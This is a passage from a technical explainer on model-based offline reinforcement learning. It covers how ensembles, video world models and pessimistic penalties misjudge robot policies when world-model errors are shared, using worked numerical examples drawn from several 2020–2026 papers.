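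Liu and colleagues' own selector, *LSTD-Tournament*, checks values instead of states. If candidate $i$ gives the correct action values $Q_i$ for policy $\pi$, then $Q_i(s,a)$ equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, on average. The remaining differences should average zero under any weighting of the recorded states and actions. The selector uses each candidate's values as weights in turn and picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case result:

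$$\max_{k}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|$$

This formula does not square individual errors, so random noise averages out. In the Hopper tests, the formula was the most reliable selector overall and generally outperformed more complicated selectors that had access to the models. The tests covered one simulated robot, and Liu and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

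The theory assumes that the set of candidates includes a correct one. In experiments, removing the true environment and moving the remaining candidates further from it made all methods less accurate. The methods also did worse when the recordings covered little of what the target policy does. An ensemble with a shared bias can both lack a correct candidate and have recordings with poor coverage.

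The protocol also measures absolute error, not regret, and a selector can reduce the error while increasing the regret. Suppose a model overestimates three policies worth 60, 70 and 80 by 20 points each, and the selector finds a perfect model for only the best policy. The estimates become 80, 90 and 80. The average error falls from 20 to 13.3 points, but the engineers now deploy the policy worth 70 instead of the one worth 80. The original ranking was right because every estimate was off by the same amount, which may no longer hold when different policies are evaluated in different models.

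### Putting a new policy to the vote

Another option is to keep all the models and use them to decide how long to train a policy before collecting more real data. ME-TRPO, an algorithm by Kurutach and colleagues, pauses after every five policy updates, runs the old and new policies in each model of the ensemble, and counts the models in which the new policy has the higher predicted return. Training continues as long as that count is more than 70% of the ensemble, which means at least four models in an ensemble of five. If the share drops too low, the algorithm allows a few more updates in case performance recovers, and then returns to the real environment.

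The vote protects against mistakes that the members make independently. Suppose a change lowers a policy's real value by 5 points, and each member's estimate of the change has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. A single model would rate the change as an improvement 31% of the time, while at least four out of five would do so only about 3% of the time.

If the members also share a bias of 25 points in favour of the new policy, each member's estimate shows an improvement of 20 points on average. The worse policy then passes the vote more than 99% of the time, and the vote is unanimous in 89% of cases. Adding members would make the decision more consistent but would not remove the shared bias. In a very large ensemble, about 98% of members would rate the worse policy higher, so it would pass every time. Without the shared bias, a very large ensemble would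 reject it every time.

Ensemble members can also agree on the wrong choice among the three policies. If five members estimate the value of the best policy, worth 80, at between 83 and 87, and that of the worst, worth 60, at between 98 and 102, then replacing the best policy with the worst looks like an improvement under all five.

The rule also ignores the size of each predicted change. If four members predict a gain of 0.1 points and the fifth predicts a loss of 50 points because the robot falls, the new policy still passes.

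In ME-TRPO, a mistaken vote is usually temporary, because the algorithm next runs the policy in the real environment and retrains the models on what happens. Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping according to the policy's real performance. They found that this was not the best rule, because it was too cautious and the lack of exploration left the models poorly trained. The ensemble vote worked well across the environments. Engineers who use a vote to approve a policy for deployment cannot correct a mistake this way, so the vote's success in ME-TRPO is little evidence of how safe their decision would be.

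### Wrong states with useful values

A model can also get the states wrong and still support good decisions, as long as it preserves the values. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, build a planner around this possibility. The task is to reach any requested goal using only recorded behaviour. Each step before the goal costs 1 point, so a state that is $d$ steps from the goal has the return

$$R(d) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

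At $\gamma = 0.99$, this return is −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and −63.4 for one 100 steps away. Any later state in a recording can serve as a goal, so the training targets can be computed by counting steps, without bootstrapping. VPFlow trains its latent world model only to make the value of each imagined state match this return, so the imagined state does not have to resemble the encoding of the next real image.

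VPFlow reached the goal in 63.2% of attempts on 17 state-based datasets from OGBench, a set of simulated movement and manipulation tasks. The best method without a world model reached it in 32.9%. On 13 image-based datasets, the success rates were 37.6% and 27.5%.

Hu and Xu then trained the same system to predict the next latent state instead. This reduced the state error by one to eight orders of magnitude on four datasets, but did not improve success on any of them. Success fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one manipulation task and from 79.2% to zero on an image-based task.

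The last comparison is weaker evidence against state prediction than it seems, because the encoder on that task had learned a code that was easy to predict but useless for planning. A tiny error in predicting latent states can mean that the model predicts well or that the states have all become nearly the same. Other designs include safeguards against this collapse, but VPFlow's architecture does not.

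More direct evidence comes from successful episodes on another image-based task. Over 16 steps, the value-trained model's imagined states were further from the real ones, in relative terms, than the state-trained model's, but the learned critic typically assigned them values closer to those of the encoded real states. If the critic overrated both the imagined and real states, this comparison would not show it. The recorded agent also went on to reach every goal in the training data, so the critic had no examples of goals that were not reached.

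The values are useful only for actions close to the recorded ones. In VPFlow, a policy network trained partly to imitate the data turns random noise into actions, and the planner searches for the noise that leads to the most predicted progress. Across all 30 datasets, this raised success from 28.0% without search to 52.1%. When Hu and Xu applied a standard search method to the noise, success was 40.2%, but it fell to 10.0% when they applied the same method to the actions themselves. They attribute the difference to actions outside the data that scored well in the model but failed in the environment.

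## Do video world models overrate robot policies that fail?

Unlike VPFlow, *video world models* show what a plan would look like. They take camera images and a series of robot movements and generate the frames that should follow, so a viewer can see whether, for example, the robot gets a cup onto a shelf. This lets researchers test policies on tasks for which nobody has written a reward function. But if the model shows success where the real robot would fail, it overrates the worst policies the most, because they fail most often.

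### From predicted frames to a success rate

Ctrl-World, a video model of a robot arm, serves as the baseline in several recent studies. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it generates video in a loop. In each round, the model takes six recent frames in compressed form and the next five target positions of the robot's hand, and generates five new frames for each of three cameras. It adds these frames to its memory and uses them to generate the next five. Fourteen rounds produce about 11 seconds of video from a single real observation.

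A policy supplies the target positions. It is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At the end, a person or a *vision-language model*, a network that answers questions about images, judges whether the video shows the completed task. If six of ten imagined episodes look successful, the predicted success rate is 60%, which researchers compare with the rate on the real robot.

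The reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and there is no critic, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the last few frames. Shortening the rollout doesn't help here, because a video that stops before the gripper opens can't show the cup falling.

The model can receive the policy's actions in two ways. A *replay* test uses actions that the policy already took in the real environment or a simulator (an open-loop rollout). In a *reactive* test, the policy responds to the generated frames (a closed-loop rollout), so an error in the video can change the policy's next action. Suppose the gripper misses the cup but the video shows the cup in its grasp. In a replay test, the recorded actions continue unchanged, including any second attempt at the grasp. In a reactive test, the policy moves on to the shelf because the frames show the cup in the gripper.

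### Why a model might ignore a bad action

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Failures are costly to collect, and many teams filter them out. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that a model trained on such data combines a strong expectation based on the first image, $o_0$, with a weak correction for the actions, $\mathbf{a}$:

$$p(\text{video} \mid o_0, \mathbf{a}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid o_0)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid o_0, \mathbf{a})$$

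For example, suppose 95% of the training videos that start with a cup on a table end in success, so the odds of success are 19 to 1. Now suppose the robot opens its gripper too early. If the correction favours failure by only 5 to 1, the odds of success are 3.8 to 1, and the model shows success 79% of the time. If the correction favoured failure by 1,000 to 1, as it should for an error this obvious, the model would show success about 2% of the time.

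A short proof in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *World Models Dream of Success*, shows why the correction can stay weak. Suppose each situation $x$ appears in the training data with only one action, $\pi(x)$. For any predictor of success $f(x,a)$, define

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

This second predictor ignores the action, yet it matches $f$ on every training example and so has the same training loss. The training loss therefore does not require a network to use the action, although the network may still learn to do so by generalising from similar situations in which the robot did something else.

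If one action succeeds and another fails in the same situation, a predictor that ignores the action can do no better than predict a 50% chance of success for both. This gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per example under the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

The failures are missing from the data that every member of an ensemble would share, so the members could all predict the same false success.

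### How often failures look like successes

The *failure optimism rate* is the share of action sequences known to fail for which a world model predicts success. Yang and colleagues estimate it by keeping the first image of a successful episode and altering the actions so that the robot grips too weakly, releases too early, lets the object slip, shakes on contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots. For models that take text instead of motor commands, the instruction describes the mistake. A vision-language model judges seven frames from late in the video by majority vote. On held-out examples, the benchmark's automatic judges agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

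Nine of the 12 model configurations showed success for more than half of the altered actions. This rate, called failure optimism, ranged from 12.8% for Wan 2.1, a general video generator, to 87.2% for the two 14-billion-parameter versions of DreamDojo, a robot world model. Further training on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot raised the share of normal tasks that the smaller DreamDojo completed from 14% to 92%, but also raised its failure optimism from 51.3% to 76.9%. The same training left the larger DreamDojo's failure optimism at 87.2%, so the evidence that training only on successes raises failure optimism comes from one pair of models.

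These rates are accurate only if every altered action really would fail. Xu and colleagues altered actions in the same six ways, ran them in a simulator, and found that 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Even at the highest severity, only 158 of 336 failed. Their robot and tasks were different, so MiraBench's altered actions may fail much more often. Still, some of the successes that MiraBench counts as false are probably correct predictions.

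A low rate of failure optimism can also be misleading. Wan 2.1 had the lowest rate but completed only 58% of normal tasks, and a model that seldom shows a task succeeding will also seldom show a false success. The rate means little without the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of successful action sequences for which the model predicts failure.

Xu and colleagues report both rates for outcomes they verified by running the actions. Their main test used Cosmos Policy, a network that predicts a robot's actions, future images and a value for success. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success.

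The released model predicted success for 79.1% of 484 verified failures. It also predicted success for 69.5% of the 1,196 altered sequences that succeeded, so failures were slightly more likely than successes to get a high value. The average value was 0.601 for the failing actions and 0.603 for the successful actions they were made from. The model's main fault was therefore that its values hardly depended on the action, rather than that they were high.

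Familiar scenes may have made this worse. Of the 484 failures, 431 started from demonstrations that were also in the model's official training data. On the other 53, the released model's failure optimism was only 26.4%. The model may have memorised how each familiar scene ends, but the 53 failures come from just three demonstrations, so the difference may instead be due to the tasks.

### Training on failures that really happened

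Xu and colleagues used the argument about paired outcomes to repair the model. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration, keeps the actions the same up to a chosen moment, and then changes them by different amounts. The team runs each version, records what happens, and adds both failures and successes to the original training data. Failures get a target value of zero. The network and its training objective stay the same.

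For LIBERO, they added 242 failures and 580 successes, all from LIBERO-Goal, one of the four task suites. The table compares two models given the same amount of further training, one on the official data alone and the other on the official data plus the new examples. The last column gives the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

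| Task suite | Failure optimism | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

On Goal, the average value of failing actions fell from 0.602 to 0.300, while that of successful ones fell only from 0.605 to 0.582. So the model learned to tell them apart, though it also raised some extra false alarms. The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs. The worst run gave 43.0%, and the average was 37.9%.

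The model predicts failure for nearly everything in LIBERO-10, so LIBERO-10 has the lowest failure optimism in the table and the least useful predictions. The threshold may be part of the reason. Training discounts a success by 0.99 for each remaining step, so the target is below 0.5 when success is 69 or more steps away, and LIBERO-10 tasks are long.

The gains on Goal also depended on the type of mistake. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early release, but hardly changed for overshooting, slipping or shaking. For a tilted wrist it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false alarm rate nearly doubled, from 35.0% to 68.4%. The model seems to have partly learned to predict failure from the tilt itself, though most of the tilted sequences in the test succeeded.

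Adding failures collected by running the policy was less effective than adding altered demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared 140 of these failures with 140 altered demonstrations, matched by task. After equal training, the average gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the policy's failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. Training on the policy's failures lowered the values of good and bad actions almost equally. The two sets also differed in when and how the robot failed, so the shared beginnings may not be the only reason for the difference.

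Accurate labels also matter. When the team labelled every altered sequence a failure without checking, failure optimism on the training examples fell to 10.3%, lower than with correct labels. On new examples it was 57.9%, so evaluating only on the training examples would have favoured the worse model.

The repair can also harm the robot's behaviour, because the repaired network also chooses the robot's actions. On LIBERO, the robot's average success rate was about the same with and without the new examples. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the training setting that produced the widest value gap cut successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30. With longer training, successes recovered to 26, but the value gap halved.

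### The repair on a physical robot

Xu and colleagues also tested the repair on a real arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. This time they used Ctrl-World, which predicts only video. They compared the end of each predicted video with recordings of a real success and a real failure:

$$s = d(\text{prediction}, \text{failure}) - d(\text{prediction}, \text{success})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between compressed images, and a positive $s$ means the prediction is closer to the success. By this measure, a model further trained only on successes predicted success for 27 of 30 failing sequences, and the repaired model did so for 10.

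The measure exaggerates optimism somewhat. In the first half of the test, three volunteers watched the predictions for 15 failing sequences without knowing which model had made them. The majority judged 8 of the unrepaired model's videos successful, where the distance measure had counted 13. For the repaired model they judged none successful, where it had counted 6. (The unrepaired model here had only adapted to the scene, without the longer training on successes.)

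The repaired model learned from 145 recordings and the comparison model from 31, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. But adding 24 successful altered sequences to the smaller set did not improve results on the distance measure, which suggests that training on failures mattered. Repairing the model on the cup task did not make it better at predicting failures when the robot had to pick up a cube.

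All these tests used fixed lists of actions. Xu and colleagues state that they did not test whether the repaired models rank policies better.

### From false successes to wrong rankings

The two error rates show what would happen to a ranking. Let $p$ be a policy's real success rate, $f$ the failure optimism rate and $m$ the false alarm rate. The predicted success rate is

$$\hat p = p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + (1-m-f)\,p$$

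If $f$ and $m$ are the same for every policy, the order is right when $f + m$ is less than 1 and reversed when it is greater than 1. The next table applies the formula to the two Cosmos Policy models on LIBERO-Goal, assuming that their error rates on altered demonstrations also hold for whole policies. The last column uses Ctrl-World's error rates in a policy test described below.

| Real success rate | Cosmos Policy as released | After the repair | Ctrl-World |
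|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 74% | 46% | 52% |
| 100% | 70% | 62% | 86% |

The released model would score a policy that always fails above one that always succeeds. After the repair, the order would be right, although the estimates would still be far off. Even a high failure optimism rate $f$ leaves the ranking correct if it is the same for all policies and false alarms are rare enough. But $f$ probably differs between policies. A policy that narrowly misses the cup is easier to mistake for a success than one that never approaches it, so it could rank above a policy that succeeds slightly more often.

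The Ctrl-World figures come from *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four vision-language-action policies in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator of two-armed robots. There were three tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block from one hand to the other, and placing a pair of shoes. Each policy ran 60 episodes, with ten starting positions per task in each of two visual settings. The world models then received the recorded actions from all 240 episodes, so this was a replay test. Human judges, who did not know which model or policy they were watching, decided whether each video showed a success.

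In the simulator, 144 of the 240 episodes failed. Ctrl-World showed success in 26 of those, a failure optimism rate of 18%, and showed failure in 13 of the 96 episodes that succeeded, so it overestimated the average success rate by 5.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues report that the overestimation was clearest where the real success rate was low, often because the video showed a completed task after a missed grasp.

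The formula predicts this pattern because false successes can occur only in failed episodes, and bad policies fail more often. Given its two error rates, Ctrl-World should overrate policies that succeed less than about 57% of the time and underrate the rest. But the line Li and colleagues fitted to their results is steeper than constant error rates would give, and it lies above the true success rate throughout, so the error rates probably varied between tasks and policies.

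Their own model, DreamTrue, had 12 false successes and 11 false failures. Across the 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, the average error in the success rate fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The rank correlation rose from 0.850 to 0.937.

DreamTrue learned from altered actions that nobody executed. Annotators marked visible faults in generated videos, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it, and a second network learned to detect these faults. The second network's scores then served as the reward for training the video model further. In 160 tests with altered actions, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.3%.

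Unlike CureWM, this method doesn't need a robot to carry out the altered actions. But the reward depends only on whether a video is plausible, and a video of a clean grasp can look natural even if the real gripper would have missed the cup. The policy test also doesn't isolate the effect of this training, since it compares DreamTrue only with Ctrl-World. DreamTrue's training data included recordings from RoboTwin 2.0, which may explain part of its lead.

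A correlation that covers several tasks at once can also be high even when the world model ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80% and 10%. A world model that swaps the two policies' figures ranks B above A on both tasks. Yet the Pearson correlation between its four estimates and the real rates is 0.96, because the model correctly predicts which task is easier. The correlation of 0.937 also mixes policies and tasks, and it includes only four policies.

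### When the policy reacts to the video

In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) used a reactive test called WorldGym. Three general-purpose robot policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) acted inside five world models on 17 tasks, and a vision-language model judged the videos. Scardecchia and Yang then calculated the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates across policies and tasks.

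The world models differed mainly in how they compressed images. Normally, the compression network learns only to reproduce each image. Scardecchia and Yang also trained it to produce codes that were easy to predict from the previous code and the action, or that let another network infer the action. They also gave the decoder, which turns codes back into images, an earlier frame, so that the codes didn't have to include unchanged details.

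A video model generates each frame by removing noise in several steps, and fewer steps make it faster. The table gives the correlations with ten steps and with two.

| Compression network | Ten steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without further training | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Trained to reproduce images | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Same, with an earlier frame for the decoder | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Also trained to reveal the action | 0.57 | 0.51 |
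| Also trained to be predictable | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With ten steps, the differences between the models are too small to conclude much from, because each correlation has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.10 and each world model was trained only once. With two steps, only the last two models remained useful. Giving the decoder an earlier frame made the images more accurate but did not improve policy evaluation, so a model that produces better images may not evaluate policies better.

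These correlations are well below those for DreamTrue and Ctrl-World in the replay test. Errors that feed back through the policy may be one reason, but the robots, tasks, world models and judges also differed. A direct comparison would need to run the same policies in the same world model in both kinds of test. A constant overestimate also wouldn't change a correlation, so these figures can't show whether the world models overrated the policies.

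Bardhan and colleagues tried to reduce the errors that build up when a model predicts from frames it generated itself. Ctrl-World learned by teacher forcing, which means predicting from real frames, and in its long rollouts a bowl can dissolve into a blob within seconds. Their remedy is to train the model on its own predictions, as with the legged-robot model RWM. The model first generates up to nine clips from its own output and then 16 possible continuations. Training favours the continuations that look most like the real recording.

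On rollouts of 14 clips with recorded actions, this reduced a standard measure of visual error by 14% for the external cameras. The new model, PersistWorld, was better on about 98% of the test recordings. Policy evaluation improved much less. Over three policies and three tasks, the correlation with real results was 0.822, compared with 0.796 for Ctrl-World, and with so few policies and tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

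A second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation*, changed more, falling from 0.053 to 0.006. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap to any policy that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps across policies. Like regret, it is larger when the misordered policies differ more in real performance. The low final value means that the remaining mistakes were between policies that performed almost equally well. However, both values are small, and one reversed pair could account for much of the change.

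### Training on imagined episodes

A false success does more damage if developers also use the videos for training. Suppose they keep only the imagined episodes that look successful and train the policy to imitate them. The share of those episodes that would really have failed is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-m)}$$

With Ctrl-World's error rates from the RoboTwin test, this share is 5% for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, 24% for one that succeeds 40% of the time, and 65% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. So a weak policy, which most needs the extra practice, would learn mainly from failures that look like successes. DreamTrue's lower error rates reduce the 65% figure only to 46%.

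Imagined episodes can still be useful for training. Bardhan and colleagues trained π0, a vision-language-action model, on 50 episodes generated by Ctrl-World or by PersistWorld. The task was to pick up the block in a named corner, such as the top left. On the real robot, with five attempts for each of four blocks, the original policy completed 35.0% of the task on average, compared with 55.8% after training on Ctrl-World's episodes and 66.7% after training on PersistWorld's. Twenty attempts per policy are too few to show that PersistWorld's episodes were better, but neither set made the robot worse.

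This was a single round of training on a small, fixed set of videos. Reinforcement learning inside the model would repeat the process many times, which raises the risk of model exploitation. If a slightly misplaced grasp leads to a convincing success in the video, the policy would learn to misplace its grasp, and the failure optimism rate measured at the start would no longer apply.

An intermediate option is to leave the policy unchanged and use the world model only to choose among several candidate actions. Xu and colleagues tried this in RoboCasa, using the model's predicted values, and found no statistically significant improvement in the robot's success rate.

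Xu and colleagues list their short prediction horizon as a limitation because the consequences of a bad action may appear only after the prediction ends. For example, a weak grip can look fine until the arm lifts the cup. Longer rollouts give such failures time to appear, but Bardhan and colleagues found that image quality kept falling as rollouts grew longer, even in PersistWorld.

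## What can correct an error that the whole ensemble shares?

Most offline agents guard against model error by lowering the reward wherever the world model may be wrong. In the version that *MOPO* proposed, the policy trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the reward function is known, a policy's predicted value exceeds its real value by a discounted sum over the imagined rollout. Each term in the sum is the amount by which one prediction overstates the value of the next state. Subtracting at least that much at every step therefore gives a pessimistic estimate, one that is no higher than the real value. The proof requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's true error at every state and action.

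A shared bias breaks this condition. Suppose each prediction overstates the value of the next state by 0.5, the ensemble members disagree by only 0.1, and $\lambda = 1$ would be right if disagreement equalled error. The penalty removes 0.1 per step and leaves 0.4, which adds up to about 40 points at $\gamma = 0.99$. Setting $\lambda = 5$ would remove the whole error. But in another part of the state space, the members may disagree by 0.1 and overstate the value by 0.1. $\lambda = 5$ then subtracts 0.4 too much per step and makes the estimate 40 points too low.

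Engineers can't work out the factor of 5 from the predictions alone, since the predictions would look the same with any other shared error. They can estimate it by comparing the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error on held-out recordings, as Singh did to rescale the spread of RWM-U's heads. The estimate applies only to situations like those in the recordings.

MOPO's practical version does not meet the condition either. Its $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for its own output, and the user sets $\lambda$ by hand. The paper acknowledges that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". Unlike disagreement, it can reflect a shared error in recorded situations, because the members can learn to predict more noise where they are wrong. Outside those situations, the network has to extrapolate the noise too. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared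 this measure with the model's true error on two tasks that required new behaviour, and found that it predicted the error poorly.

### A cut-off on disagreement

An agent can also avoid using the model in situations where the ensemble members disagree too much. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) adds an artificial state called HALT to the model. A rollout that enters one of these situations moves to HALT, stays there and receives a large negative reward.

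In their theory, a state and action count as known only if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be close to the true ones. Their program instead trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two models' predictions. It treats the state and action as known unless that distance exceeds a tuned threshold, even without a guarantee that the predictions are accurate.

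For the robot that could walk, crouch or kneel, a threshold of 1 would halt any rollout that enters the deep crouch, where the disagreement was 2.5. Kneeling would keep its full predicted reward of 2 because the disagreement there was 0.1, although the real reward is 0.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a variant that uses the largest disagreement between any two models that fit the data. In principle, this could expose a shared bias, because if the real environment is one of those models, none of the others can differ from it by more than that maximum. But four networks with the same architecture are a small sample of those models, and they are similar to each other.

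The cut-off worked well in tests on four simulated robots. The predicted return, including the HALT penalties, stayed close to the real return throughout training. Without the cut-off, policies for three of the robots improved at first but often deteriorated after a few hundred updates. Any shared bias in the regions the policies visited was evidently too small to do much harm. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes MOReL as the canonical method of its kind.

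### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar states

Afrin and Shihab's argument leaves two ways to correct a shared error: an extra assumption or an outside measurement. COMBO assumes that values are most likely to be too high in situations that are common in imagination and rare in the recordings. It trains the critic to give lower values to states and actions from imagined rollouts and higher values to recorded ones. Suppose a situation makes up a share $\rho$ of the policy's imagined visits and a share $d$ of the recordings, and a fraction $f$ of the critic's training data is real. When the rollouts follow the current policy, each update in effect subtracts

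$$\beta\,\frac{\rho - d}{f d + (1-f)\rho}$$

from the critic's target, where $\beta$ is a weight. At $f = 0.5$, a posture that is equally common in both sets gets no penalty. One that makes up 10% of the imagined visits and 1% of the recordings gets a penalty of about $1.6\beta$, and one that never appears in the recordings gets $2\beta$. Kneeling therefore gets the full penalty even though the members agree about it. If walking is equally common in both sets, any $\beta$ above 0.5 makes kneeling less attractive than walking.

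Yu and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is large enough, the critic's average value for the policy's starting states is no higher than the real value. The required $\beta$ depends on the model's error, so the problem of the unknown factor arises again. They choose $\beta$ without real trials, using the setting that gives unfamiliar situations the lowest values relative to recorded ones.

COMBO had the best score on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets, or 8 if the comparison includes plain imitation of the data, which scored 111.9 to COMBO's 111.1 on one of them. In a simulated robot arm task, COMBO also learned to close a door from recordings in which the reward was for opening it. It succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL.

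*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the world model itself pessimistic. It alternates between improving the policy inside the model and changing the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the recorded transitions. If none of the recordings contain kneeling, the model can learn to predict that kneeling leads to a fall, and training in the model then gives the policy no incentive to kneel.

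The theory uses the set of all models whose average squared distance from the best-fitting model, measured on the recorded situations, is at most $\xi$. The distance is the share of probability that the two models place differently. With $\xi = 0.0001$, a model in the set can differ completely from the best-fitting one in 0.01% of the recorded situations if the two agree everywhere else. The lowest value under any model in the set is a lower bound on the real value if the real environment is also in the set. If a shared bias misplaces 10% of the probability in a tenth of the recorded situations, the average squared distance is 0.001, which is larger than $\xi$, so the real environment is outside the set and the guarantee doesn't hold.

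RAMBO only approximates this worst case by gradient descent, and its adversary uses a learned critic to estimate the policy's value. The paper reports better results on D4RL than earlier methods and finds that the adversarial training was crucial to those results.

Neither method corrects a bias in the recordings themselves. In the driving log without a variable for ice, fast driving is common and never leads to a skid, so COMBO has no basis for penalising it, and RAMBO's model must still predict safe trips. RAVL's minimum over several critics would not help either, because the critics would all learn from the same log.

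*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) continues this line of work by adding a second policy that acts against the first in the imagined rollouts. This adversary can expose weaknesses in the first policy, but the world model still predicts the consequences of the adversary's actions, so a prediction error can mislead both policies.

### Comparing the model with its critic

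Filos and colleagues' signal, the difference between value estimates from rollouts of different lengths, needs only one world model and one critic. Suppose a critic that has learned from real walking assigns 100 points to the kneeling posture, and the model wrongly predicts a reward of 2 per step there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate rises from 100 without a rollout to 104.9 after 5 steps and 139.5 after 50. This rise is a warning even if every world model in an ensemble predicts the same wrong reward.

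As with the leaning robot, the comparison gives no warning if the critic has learned only from the same model. It is therefore most useful when the critic learns from real rewards, as it did in the agent that Filos and colleagues based part of their work on. They report that the differences helped agents explore, act safely in changed conditions and plan, including with camera images. They did not aim to show that this signal is better than disagreement within a separate ensemble.

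*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) instead aims to reduce the effect of the model's error on the value estimate. If a critic's value changes by at most $L_v$ points per unit of state, a prediction that is off by $e$ units can change the value by at most $L_v e$ points. For an error of 0.5 units, lowering $L_v$ from 20 to 4 reduces the largest possible value error from 10 points to 2, whether or not other models make the same mistake.

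The paper suggests that ensembles may help mainly because their varied predictions make the critic smoother. In its experiments, agents with one model and a smoothed critic outperformed agents with an ensemble. An ensemble can therefore improve a policy even if disagreement among its models is a poor measure of error.

But some real values change abruptly. In the earlier example, the robot recovers from a lean just below 3 degrees, so its value there is 100. From a lean just above 3 degrees, it falls after about 13 steps, so its value is about 12. A critic whose estimate can change by only 5 points per degree can't represent this drop, so it will overrate the robot just above 3 degrees, underrate it just below, or both.

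### Weighting imagined transitions

More recent work has returned to ensembles but uses their disagreement differently. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, train seven world models and keep every imagined transition, but give it the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\sigma}$$

in the critic's loss. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions across the models and across random samples from each. Real transitions have a weight of 1. The crouch, with a disagreement of 2.5, would get a weight of 0.29, while kneeling, with 0.1, would get 0.91. A shared error therefore keeps almost its full influence.

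Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights do not change the values the critic should converge to, as long as the weight depends only on the state and action. If a state and action occur only in imagined rollouts, the critic should therefore still converge to the wrong target, even with a very small weight. The weights do matter when there are also real transitions from the same state and action. If a real transition has a target of 50 and an imagined one has a target of 90, equal weights give a value of 70. At $\sigma = 1$ the imagined transition has a weight of 0.5 and the value falls to 63.3, but at $\sigma = 0.1$ it is still 69.

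WIMLE addresses one cause of shared error, the loss that makes every network predict an average outcome. For the robot whose foot catches on a step, that average was a torso height of 0.6 metres, between a recovery at 1.0 metre and a fall at 0.2 metres. WIMLE's models draw several random predictions for each recorded transition and train only the one closest to what happened, so one prediction can move towards the recovery and another towards the fall.

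On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, these models led to much better performance than ordinary ones with the same weighting. Removing the weights slowed learning, and early in training the agent sometimes did worse than one without a world model. Performance improved as rollouts lengthened from 1 to 6 steps and held steady at 8. The tests of weighting and rollout length used five training runs per setting. On a hurdles task, training remained stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps.

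Across 40 tasks, WIMLE usually matched or beat its rivals. It solved 8 of 14 tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, while the best rival solved 5. But all these agents learned online, so real experience could correct errors that the seven models shared. Aghabozorgi and colleagues chose the rollout length for each task by experiment, and they measured performance, not how much the models overestimated value. Their results support using weighting in training, but don't show that it can detect a shared bias.

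### The cost of pessimism

A large enough penalty can hide any overestimate, but it also makes the agent reject good policies that differ from the data. Suppose a familiar policy is worth 70 and a new one 90, and the model predicts both values correctly. If the agent subtracts 0.3 per step from the new policy because it visits unfamiliar states, the new policy's estimated value falls to 60. The agent then chooses the familiar policy and loses 20 points.

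The guarantees of the pessimistic methods include this loss. MOPO's theorem guarantees that the learned policy is worth less than any given alternative by at most $2\lambda$ times the alternative's summed estimated error. If the best policy is worth 90 and its estimated error averages 0.1 per step and sums to 10, then with $\lambda = 1$ the learned policy is worth at least 70. With $\lambda = 5$, the weight that the shared bias required, the guaranteed minimum drops to −10, which is trivial if rewards can't be negative.

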